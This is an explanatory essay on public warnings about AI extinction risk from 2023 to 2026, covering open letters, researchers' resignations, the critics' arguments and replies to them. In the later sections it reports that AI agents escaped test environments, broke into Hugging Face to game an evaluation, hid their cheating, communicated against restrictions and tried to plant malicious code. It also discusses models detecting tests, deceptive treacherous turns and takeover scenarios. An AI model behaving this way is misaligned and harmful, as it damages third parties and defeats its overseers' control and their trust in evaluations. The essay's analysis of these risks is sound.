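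Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track sales of advanced chips, and lower the legal limit on computing power as training methods improved. They would enforce the ban even against countries that had not agreed to it, by airstrike on a rogue data centre if necessary. The proposal makes sense if extinction is otherwise close to certain, but accepting a higher chance of war between nuclear powers looked reckless to anyone who put the risk at a few per cent. People laughed when a reporter read out his prediction of extinction at a White House briefing the next day.

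### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

People took Geoffrey Hinton's warnings seriously. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and LeCun. On 1 May, the New York Times reported that he had left Google. He was 75 and gave his age as one reason, but he also wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how it would affect Google. He said the company had acted responsibly.

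Geoffrey Hinton told MIT Technology Review, in an interview Fortune (2023) quoted, "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. He had thought this was 30 to 50 years away or more. He had also long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain, but the new language models made him doubt it. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton pointed out the models had far fewer connections than a human brain, yet knew about a thousand times as much as a person. He thought their way of learning might be better than the brain's.

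Hinton's other reason was that digital systems can pool what they learn. The abstract of his talk later that year, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023), explains that thousands of identical copies of a model can each study different data. Each copy works out how its weights should change, and averaging those changes gives every copy the benefit of what the others have learned. A person who understands quantum mechanics has to teach it to somebody else slowly, through words. This is a real advantage of computers that better education will not remove. GPT-4's broader knowledge is weaker evidence, because knowing more than any person is different from reasoning better, and GPT-4 still reasoned unreliably.

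Hinton then made the familiar argument about instrumental convergence, which he expected to apply once people let AI systems set their own subgoals. A system could gain control without a body, he argued, by learning manipulation from "everything Machiavelli ever wrote" and getting people to act for it. He had no solution and thought it naive to expect anyone to stop, given the competition between companies and between countries. He mattered to the debate less for new arguments than for his standing as an AI researcher, which made it hard to accuse him of not understanding the technology.

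Bengio's change of mind was more gradual. He had helped with the pause letter, but his public reasons for signing it were mostly political. He told reporters in March that governments needed time to understand and audit the systems, and that he saw a "conflict between democratic values and the ways these tools are being developed". When Hinton left Google, AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* still listed Bengio alongside LeCun as not quite agreeing with him. Later in May, Bengio published an essay, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, which argued that human-level AI is possible because brains are biological machines. It reasoned that a computer that could learn as well as a person would surpass people, because it would also have the speed and memory of computers. Such a system could become dangerous if somebody gave it goals of its own that did not include human welfare,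 whether or not its maker intended this.

Like Hinton, Yoshua Bengio had revised his forecast. In July he told a Senate committee that he had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away and now believed it could come within a few years or decades. On 31 May he told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work, the New Statesman reported, and called the experience "challenging, emotionally speaking". Both men changed their views because of the speed of progress, and neither pointed to a system that had tried to take power. Rapid progress supports the argument's first premise, that machines may surpass people, but doesn't bear on the other premises.

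### Altman before the Senate

Sam Altman testified on 16 May before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, alongside an IBM executive and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the pause letter. Earlier that year, according to Fortune (2023), Altman had said at an investors' event that the worst case from AI was "lights-out for all of us". He was more guarded under oath. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out a line Altman had written in 2015 calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman responded by talking about jobs, and Marcus then told the senators that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. When pressed, Altman said he most feared that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", and that the technology could "go quite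 wrong".

Altman asked Congress to create an agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw a licence. Companies would have to show, for example, that a model could not copy itself and escape onto other computers, and independent auditors would check. It was unusual for the head of a fast-growing company to ask for licensing, and critics suspected him of seeking regulatory capture, since established companies could meet the requirements more easily than new ones. Altman replied that the rules should spare smaller companies and open-source projects. He also told the senators that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months.

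### The one-sentence statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. Its signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with threats like pandemics and nuclear war. The AI researcher David Krueger had proposed limiting it to a single sentence. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Fortune that a longer text might bury the message and that "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). People had just objected to many details of the pause letter. The organisers also wanted to make it easier for experts to voice a fear that many had been reluctant to discuss in public.

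More than 350 people initially signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI extinction risk (Goudarzi, 2023). The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Hinton, Bengio and professors at Chinese universities among the signatories. The center had confirmed each signature by email or in person.

The letter asked for a specific policy without mentioning extinction, while the statement mentioned extinction without asking for a specific policy, so someone could sign either one and reject the other.

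| | Signed the statement | Did not sign the statement |
|---|---|---|
| **Signed the letter** | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark | Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak |
| **Did not sign the letter** | Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei, Geoffrey Hinton, Bill Gates | Yann LeCun, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender |

Altman's stated objection to the pause letter was that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer noted that the 22-word statement was hardly more nuanced, and inferred that the company heads liked it because it made their technology sound powerful without restricting them. This is probably a large part of the explanation, and it also fits the critics' charge that such warnings are marketing. The signatures may still have been sincere, as Altman had been writing about the danger since 2015. A company that stopped alone would also have given up its lead to competitors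 that might care less about safety. The Future of Life Institute believed that the companies would have liked a pause if everybody had joined in. But signing the statement committed the companies to nothing, so their signatures are poor evidence of what they would have given up.

Hinton had avoided criticising any company while he worked for Google, so his absence from the letter is weak evidence of his views on AI. Gates had explained that he did not think asking one group to pause would solve the problem.

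LeCun disagreed with the letter's premise. In response to the statement, he wrote that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist. He added that discussing how to make it safe was premature until somebody had a design for an AI as clever as a dog. No leader at Meta signed the statement. Bender rejected both documents because she thought they diverted attention from what corporations were doing to people "in the name of 'A.I.'". Hendrycks responded to this kind of criticism by saying that societies can manage several risks at once.

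### What became of the pause

No company agreed to pause. OpenAI did hold off training GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, so on a narrow reading it may have done what the letter asked, but nobody could verify this. Its competitors kept working on their own models, with Anthropic releasing Claude 2 in July 2023 and Google releasing Gemini that December. Musk, the letter's best-known signatory, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023. A year after the letter, the Future of Life Institute complained that companies had instead put "vast investments" into the infrastructure for training even larger systems.

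Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist who signed the letter, thought it had given companies "some cover" for being cautious, though he admitted that nobody could know whether they would otherwise have gone faster. The effect on governments is easier to see. When a reporter asked about the extinction statement, the White House press secretary said the country had to mitigate AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities. British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak reposted the statement and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully" at the matter. In November he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

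## Why did the warnings reach a mass audience in 2026?

Governments had largely stopped talking about extinction by early 2025. At an AI summit in Paris that February, US Vice President JD Vance told other leaders that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Politicians wanted growth and data centres. Dario Amodei made headlines in May with a warning about jobs, predicting that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. GPT-5 disappointed many users in August, and superintelligence began to look further away. A year later, a 27-year-old researcher posted seven messages about extinction on X, and they drew more than 100 million views within days.

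### Three warnings in 2025

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would handle AGI responsibly. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published "AI 2027", a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds AI systems mainly to do AI research. Each generation of systems speeds up work on the next. By the autumn of 2027 they are making about a year's worth of progress every week, and the staff find signs that their best model has been deceiving them. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company carries on because a Chinese rival is only months behind, and officials come to rely on a successor model that eventually kills humanity with biological weapons. In the other, the company goes back to models whose reasoning people can read, and humanity survives, but a small committee of executives and officials ends up controlling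 superintelligence.

*AI 2027* turned I. J. Good's 1965 argument into a forecast with dates that critics could check. Ali Farhadi, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, saw no scientific evidence behind it. A physicist who blogs as titotal found that part of the underlying model predicted superhuman programmers within a few years almost regardless of how capable current systems were. Kokotajlo and his co-authors revised the model, and he later moved his own best guess to around 2030. These faults affect the date more than the mechanism. If AI takes over AI research in 2030 instead of 2027, people face the same choice three years later. Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look*, and it caused a stir among AI researchers and journalists.

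In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. It argues that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like present methods. Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, the book says, so nobody knows what goals the systems have. Its main analogy is evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes, yet people invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce goals just as remote from what developers wanted, and think a superintelligence would use the planet to pursue those goals instead of keeping people alive. They admit that they can't predict how it would win, but compare this to a beginner who can't predict a chess program's moves and can still expect to lose. They propose a worldwide ban enforced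 by treaty, much as Yudkowsky did in 2023, and now suggest a limit of eight top-end chips for anyone outside international monitoring.

The book became a New York Times bestseller. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, praised it, while New Scientist's reviewer rejected its thesis. The philosopher William MacAskill, another founder of effective altruism, took the risk seriously but found the argument weak. Like Thorstad, he argued that imperfect alignment need not give a system goals bad enough to kill everyone. He also objected to the analogy with evolution, because developers can test a model and train it again, and evolution involves no such inspection. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a system clever enough to be dangerous might behave well until it no longer needs to, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. That possibility makes good test results less reassuring, but it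 does not justify the certainty of the book's title.

In October the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, the Superintelligence Statement. It called for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in". The institute's 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause, but this ban would last until both conditions were met, so the burden of proof would fall on the companies. Scientists disagree so much about the risk that the first condition alone could keep the ban in place for decades. Dean Ball, who had recently worked on AI policy at the White House, complained that the statement was too vague to turn into policy, and it doesn't specify who would judge whether either condition was met.

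More than 800 people signed the statement on superintelligence at first, and the total later passed 100,000. The signers included Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The heads of the frontier AI companies did not sign. The campaign showed that people with very different politics could agree to oppose superintelligence, but it did not make superintelligence a common topic of conversation among the general public.

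### From Sharma's resignation to "Pacing the Frontier"

Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril". He named AI alongside biological weapons and a series of connected crises, but he made no specific accusation against Anthropic and did not explain what AI might do to his readers. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the letter still drew roughly a million views and 5,000 reposts in 48 hours.

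In July Kokotajlo's organisation, the nonprofit AI Futures Project, followed its scenario with a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its six authors think people cannot prevent superintelligence indefinitely but can stretch the transition from a single year to about a decade. They want the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown", in which several companies in several countries would scale up slowly in view of one another. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check their work. The extra time is meant to help with job losses, the concentration of power and loss of control. Kokotajlo conceded that governments would probably not listen.

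The same month, 1,171 employees of the frontier companies made a more modest request. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they asked the US government to "support an international effort" to build technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means limiting how fast the most capable models improve, rather than stopping work on them. The signatories were not yet asking anyone to slow down, but they wanted the tools ready before they were needed. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, after which progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. No company or country wanted to slow down alone, and there was no way to slow everyone down together.

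This time OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, signed. Nobody from OpenAI had been among the prominent signatories of the 2023 pause letter. Amodei signed with several other founders of Anthropic, and was the only chief executive among the 20 people listed first. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division, signed too, although none of Meta's leaders had signed the 2023 extinction statement. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, also signed.

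The signatories' personal comments show they wanted different things from the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said people must slow it down to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not American, cared about the liberties of the free world and wanted the United States to lead. As with the 2023 extinction statement, signing committed no company to anything. But the signatories were running the research they proposed to pace, and they named a particular process that worried them, the automation of their own jobs.

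### Escaped agents and new models

During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Associated Press). OpenAI's case was more serious. Hundreds of its agents compromised Hugging Face, a popular platform for sharing AI models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the national security specialist Connor Martin says the agents organised themselves to cheat on their assigned tasks and hid what they were doing. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, another nonprofit.

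Earlier evidence that AI systems might evade control came mostly from situations that researchers had set up. The Hugging Face incident had real victims, and nobody at OpenAI wanted the result. It therefore supports the claims that training can produce systems that act against their developers' intentions and that such systems may get around restrictions to reach a goal. However, the goal in this case was a good score, and people regained control. Joe Benton, a former member of Anthropic's safety team, thinks Anthropic avoided an equally severe incident partly by luck.

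Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday, September 3, with large gains in science, coding and cybersecurity, and that OpenAI's leaders and Nvidia head Jensen Huang then talked openly of the arrival of AGI. On Sunday, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". On Tuesday, it revealed that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics.

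Two OpenAI employees warned of dangers from the kind of system their company was building. Pachocki wrote in "An Alien Mind", an essay published that Sunday, that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". Dean Ball, who had earlier dismissed the Superintelligence Statement, warned of agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control.

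### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon posted his resignation on the evening of Tuesday 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, which makes models more capable, rather than on safety. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He expected that AI systems would soon be superhuman, able to "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and he denied that this was marketing. In his experience, executives and senior researchers expressed fear in private but softened their language in public to sound sensible.

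*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. Researchers saw the danger and carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon, who was leaving the industry altogether, also thought private companies should not decide by themselves whether to build such systems.

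In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before he could keep any of his shares. He therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned equity in OpenAI, so a fall in the value of AI companies could cost him money. This makes a publicity motive unlikely, though it has no bearing on whether he was right about the danger.

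The interview was more measured than the posts. Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners in overseeing its models. He thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pressing on. He also said that models now routinely recognised when someone was testing them and reasoned about it, which makes good test results harder to trust. His charge of irresponsibility was thus mainly a judgement about where the race was heading, and he did not reveal any hidden misconduct.

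Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon publicly. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade. That period runs to about 2036, whereas Coxon had referred to the end of the decade, so the estimate does not confirm Coxon's timing. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

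Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that more senior employees are generally more concerned (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). Benton, who had left Anthropic two weeks before, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". All of them had worked on safety, and people who choose that work are likely to be more worried than their colleagues. Coxon himself wrote that many at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized" the concern.

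Paul Christiano gave the fullest argument. He had led alignment at OpenAI, helped invent the method of training models on human preferences, and headed safety at the US government's AI testing centre. On 9 September he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He argues that once AI can do all of AI research, recursive self-improvement could bring more algorithmic progress in six months than people have made since inventing the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, nearly ten years ago. A shortage of computing power might still hold this progress back.

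Christiano connects this with companies' use of reinforcement learning to train agents. The method rewards an agent for successful results, and the agent might learn to pursue reward by seeking power and hiding what it did. Christiano thinks the recent incidents show that this possibility is more than theoretical. He estimated the risk of losing control at 4% over one year and 15% over three. That leaves 11 percentage points for the second and third years, so he expected the danger to grow. He said the figures were meant to communicate his beliefs and that he had no model that could produce precise ones. The argument is weakest on the speed of self-improvement, where Christiano himself calls the evidence "very uncertain".

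At a defence conference on 10 September, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, dismissed the reaction as a "doom loop" in which fears about jobs, data centres and change had "coalesced in one well-written tweet". He thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and work with the government could limit the harms, but he did not address the technical argument. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026) reports that he was also in a dispute with Anthropic. He had helped lead talks over the safeguards the company wanted on military uses of its models. The talks had collapsed, and the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a threat to its supply chain.

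Others saw a publicity stunt. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion, and Axios noted that many people read Hubinger's post either as a blunder or as "fear marketing". The marketing explanation doesn't fit well with an admission that the company had no plan to control the product it was building towards. AI shares also fell the following week, after Amodei and rival chief executives called for slower progress.

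### Why this post and not the earlier ones?

Lichtenberg compares Coxon's audience with those of Sharma and of Jan Leike, who resigned as a head of alignment at OpenAI in May 2024.

| | Leike, May 2024 | Sharma, February 2026 | Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company** | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| **Work** | Alignment | Safeguards | Pre-training |
| **Best-known words** | "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" | "the world is in peril" | "gambling with our lives" |
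| **Views on X** | 6.1 million | About 1 million in 48 hours | More than 100 million within days |

By 13 September, Coxon had 169 million views on X, 28 times as many as Leike, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). One person can view a post several times, so the number of people was smaller, but the gap is far too wide to come from how views are counted. Coxon was also the least senior of the three, which rules out fame as an explanation.

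Growing resentment of AI is one explanation. Lichtenberg notes that local opposition to data centres was hardly visible when Leike resigned and became a majority view in February and March 2026. By September, many Americans blamed AI companies for their electricity bills and were ready to think badly of them. Michael's remark about fears coalescing in a tweet is a hostile version of the same explanation. Growing resentment explains the difference between 2024 and 2026 well. It explains less well why Sharma, who resigned just as opinion was turning, got a sixth of Leike's audience, or why 1,171 insiders did not cause a similar reaction in July.

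Martin puts the Hugging Face incident first among the causes of the wider shift in opinion. Neither Leike nor Sharma could point to anything like it. People hear a warning about machines escaping control differently after some have escaped, and Coxon cited the recent incidents as evidence. But the order of events is unclear. Lichtenberg says two OpenAI models escaped a test environment before the July statement, while Axios dates the Hugging Face compromise to August. If Lichtenberg is right, news of an escape was not enough by itself to win the July signatories a mass audience.

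Of the possible explanations, gains in AI capability best fit the timing. Coxon resigned five days after the release of GPT-6 Astra and on the same day that OpenAI announced the Millennium Prize proof. His claim that superhuman systems were coming "soon" would have sounded less plausible in 2024. Martin adds that more people were using AI themselves and could see how powerful it had become. But nobody has surveyed the people who read or shared the posts, so it is unknown how many had noticed the new model or the proof.

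Insiders' candour prolonged the story. In 2024 Altman had agreed with Leike that OpenAI had more to do, but he did not talk about the chance of everyone dying. Hubinger gave a number and said that his company had no solution. Axios judged that this made the warning "vastly more explosive", because outsiders heard it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Among researchers who discuss p(doom) at work, 10% can be shorthand for not knowing. Hinton and Musk had given similar figures for years, but most of the public was hearing them for the first time. Martin names Amodei's essay calling for slower progress as the most immediate cause, but it came out the weekend after the resignation, when Coxon's post had passed 150 million views. The essay can therefore explain only why the subject stayed in the news.

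Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but the best-known line in Leike's was about one company's priorities. Sharma's warning was so broad that it was barely about AI. Coxon told readers plainly that they might die within a few years and that the people responsible privately agreed. This difference in wording probably helped Coxon's warning reach a mass audience, though nobody can measure how much.

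Luck may also have mattered. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for a process in which people find a claim more plausible each time they encounter it, so they repeat it and others encounter it more often. Something as trivial as which accounts share a post first can start one. Cascades spread true claims as readily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right. The incidents and the new models are the most likely reasons people in 2026 were ready to believe such a warning. They may have seized on this particular one because of its wording, Hubinger's reply and chance.

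### Should people who fear AI leave the companies building it?

Bengio told the UN Security Council on 23 September that the world was in a "moment of global awakening". His speech, which he published as *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, focused on AI agents that had escaped containment and done things that would be crimes if a person did them. Two weeks later, he wrote an open letter to the AI companies' staff in the newsletter Transformer, "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies" (Bengio, 2026). He addressed it to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work".

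He began by writing that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, until ChatGPT made that impossible. He accepted that staff had real reasons to stay, above all their access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the companies' belief that they had to get ahead of China or of each other, since none of them was prepared to build such systems safely. He added that Altman and Amodei had given speeches much like his at the Security Council, but that their companies had not acted as if they believed them.

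Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit he founded in 2025 to try to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. LawZero gives researchers who leave the companies somewhere to work, which earlier critics could seldom offer, but it also gives Bengio an interest in whether they leave.

His argument applies differently to capabilities and safety staff. When someone like Coxon leaves, a company loses a person who was making its models more capable, but when an alignment researcher leaves, the models may arrive just as soon and be less safe. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton writes that people who stop expect to be replaced by someone less conscientious, while people who continue risk taking part in enormous harm. The disagreement is largely about whether safety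 work makes a dangerous model less dangerous or merely easier to sell. It may do both, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

Benton left for METR to work on independent checks. Benton argues that the public might never learn that a company had lost control of its systems, and that politicians will not restrain what they cannot see. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and spoke openly. Christiano joined OpenAI's board because he thought the company could reduce the risk considerably if it "rises to the occasion", but said that joining did not mean he endorsed its safety practices.

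Christiano's decision to sit on OpenAI's board drew criticism in November, after he gave a public lecture in Toronto. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reported that he told the audience an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. He now put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, and wanted companies to stop their work on algorithms "right now". He put the chance of a broader outcome, in which AI misalignment would within a year leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally, at about 20%. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, asked why anyone who believed this would sit on OpenAI's board instead of "ripping the wires out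 of the walls". Wilkins also wrote that even odds were perhaps the best available, although Christiano had given that estimate for a world that builds AI as fast and as carelessly as it can. The question about the board is still fair, because Christiano's answer depends on whether a board member can slow the company, and after two months outsiders had little evidence of that.

Advocates also differ over what to ask of governments. Yudkowsky and Soares want an indefinite ban, and the AI Futures Project wants a delay of more than a decade. Benton would consider it a win to keep progress at its present speed, and says companies that agreed to do this together would currently risk prosecution under competition law. In October, Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in a letter calling for an international AI regulator and urging companies to make AI security breaches public (Nichols, 2026,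 *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Someone who wants a ban can support a regulator or a slowdown as a first step. But those who think any superintelligence built with present methods would be fatal believe that slowing down only postpones the catastrophe, unless people use the time to find better methods or to stop.

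## What do the critics say, and how have they been answered?

On 22 June 2023, three weeks after the extinction statement, four scientists debated in Toronto whether "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that it does, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. (Melanie Mitchell is not the Margaret Mitchell who criticised the pause letter.) The audience voted before and after the debate, and support for the resolution fell from 67% to 64%. The critics won because the debate was decided by which side gained support.

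The Munk debate on existential risk from AI was won by a small margin. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) points out that the voting system failed at the end and people voted later by email, so nobody knows how many of the original voters took part. Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but a net shift of three points could result from many people changing their minds in opposite directions.

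Critics of the argument for existential risk have never been a single camp. LeCun and Mitchell both rejected the argument, but for largely different reasons. According to von Wendt, who sided with their opponents, LeCun thought superhuman AI was possible and expected engineers to keep it docile, while Mitchell thought AI would stay below human level for a long time and that worrying about extinction took attention away from real harms. The events of 2026 have weakened some of the critics' objections much more than others.

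### Can a text predictor be dangerous?

The 2021 paper *Stochastic Parrots* described a language model as a system that strings words together according to how often they occur together, without any reference to what they mean. On this view, fluent text tempts readers to see a mind where there is none. LeCun added a mathematical argument in talks he gave in 2023. Suppose each word a model writes has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model never recovers. The chance that an answer of *n* words is still right is then

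(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If a system averages one error per thousand words, a 1,000-word answer has a 37% chance of having no errors, and a 5,000-word answer has less than a 1% chance. Such a system could not carry out a long plan, let alone seize power.

The formula is correct, but it assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, and today's agents can. They run the code they write, read the error messages and try again. If an agent repairs 99% of its mistakes, it will complete 5,000 steps at the same error rate about 95% of the time.

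LeCun also predicted at the Munk Debate that language models would soon be obsolete, according to one of von Wendt's readers. Three years later, the most capable systems are still built on them. Mitchell expected AI to remain below human level for a long time, which was wrong at least in mathematics, where an OpenAI model proved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Recent incidents also contradict the claim that such systems cannot act on their own. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions, and attacked a software repository to try to upload malicious code. Kapoor and Narayanan are prominent critics of the case for existential risk, so they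 had no motive to exaggerate.

Some of the objection still holds. Whether language models understand anything is as disputed as ever, though a break-in does the same damage either way. LeCun may also be right that text prediction alone is not enough, since developers now add reinforcement learning and software tools. His confidence that people will keep AI docile is harder to judge. The incidents show that a leading company can unintentionally build agents that are not docile, but not that docile agents are impossible.

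Several writers object to the word "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism, though it counts three major incidents in which agents got out of their test environments. Archer and Suhendra's *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026) also rejects the word but accepts that the systems pose risks. They are right about the word, since the Hugging Face agents were trying to get a better score and there is no sign that they were rebelling against anyone. But the argument for existential risk has never depended on rebellion, as in Wiener's example of a bottle factory that bankrupted its owner without having a will of its own.

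### Will AI spread slowly and stay under control?

The most developed alternative to the argument for existential risk is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. They accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but they doubt that new capabilities change the world quickly, because somebody first has to turn them into products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work.

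Narayanan and Kapoor see AI following the same pattern as electricity, which brought factories little benefit for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes could do serious harm, with good reason. One company's software for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help detect sepsis before the doctor suspects it.

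On control, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people get their power from tools, including AI, so a dangerous AI system would face people who also have AI. They think there are few important tasks at which AI would far outdo people working with AI. They also list safeguards that do not depend on solving alignment, such as monitoring, limits on what a system can access, and circuit breakers that halt it automatically. They expect companies to weed out badly misaligned systems early. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them "as quickly as possible" would be redesigned long before anyone trusted it with something important. They call deception by AI systems "a mere engineering problem", partly because developers can examine a system's internals.

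The AI advances of 2026 do not by themselves refute the thesis that AI is a normal technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warned that readers who had come round to their view after GPT-5 disappointed might have misunderstood it, since it does not depend on progress stalling. For the same reason, GPT-6 does not refute it. The American economy also still looked normal in spring 2026. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the labour market, citing unemployment below 5% and average economic growth.

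Thompson did not accept Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the dangers. They replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. It had never depended on slow adoption, since an attacker can use a new capability at once. They point out that automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years and that defenders came to rely on them, though for a time in the early internet 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline. Competitors also match the best AI models within months, so Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend money on protecting hospitals and power grids than restrict models.

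An escaped agent can also cause harm before AI is widely adopted. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that risks arise mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, and that systems would have to prove themselves in harmless settings before anyone gave them real power. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, which is supposed to be one of those harmless settings. The attack is the strongest evidence against their thesis so far in 2026. But stricter isolation might have prevented it, and people regained control afterwards, so it also supports the ordinary security engineering that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

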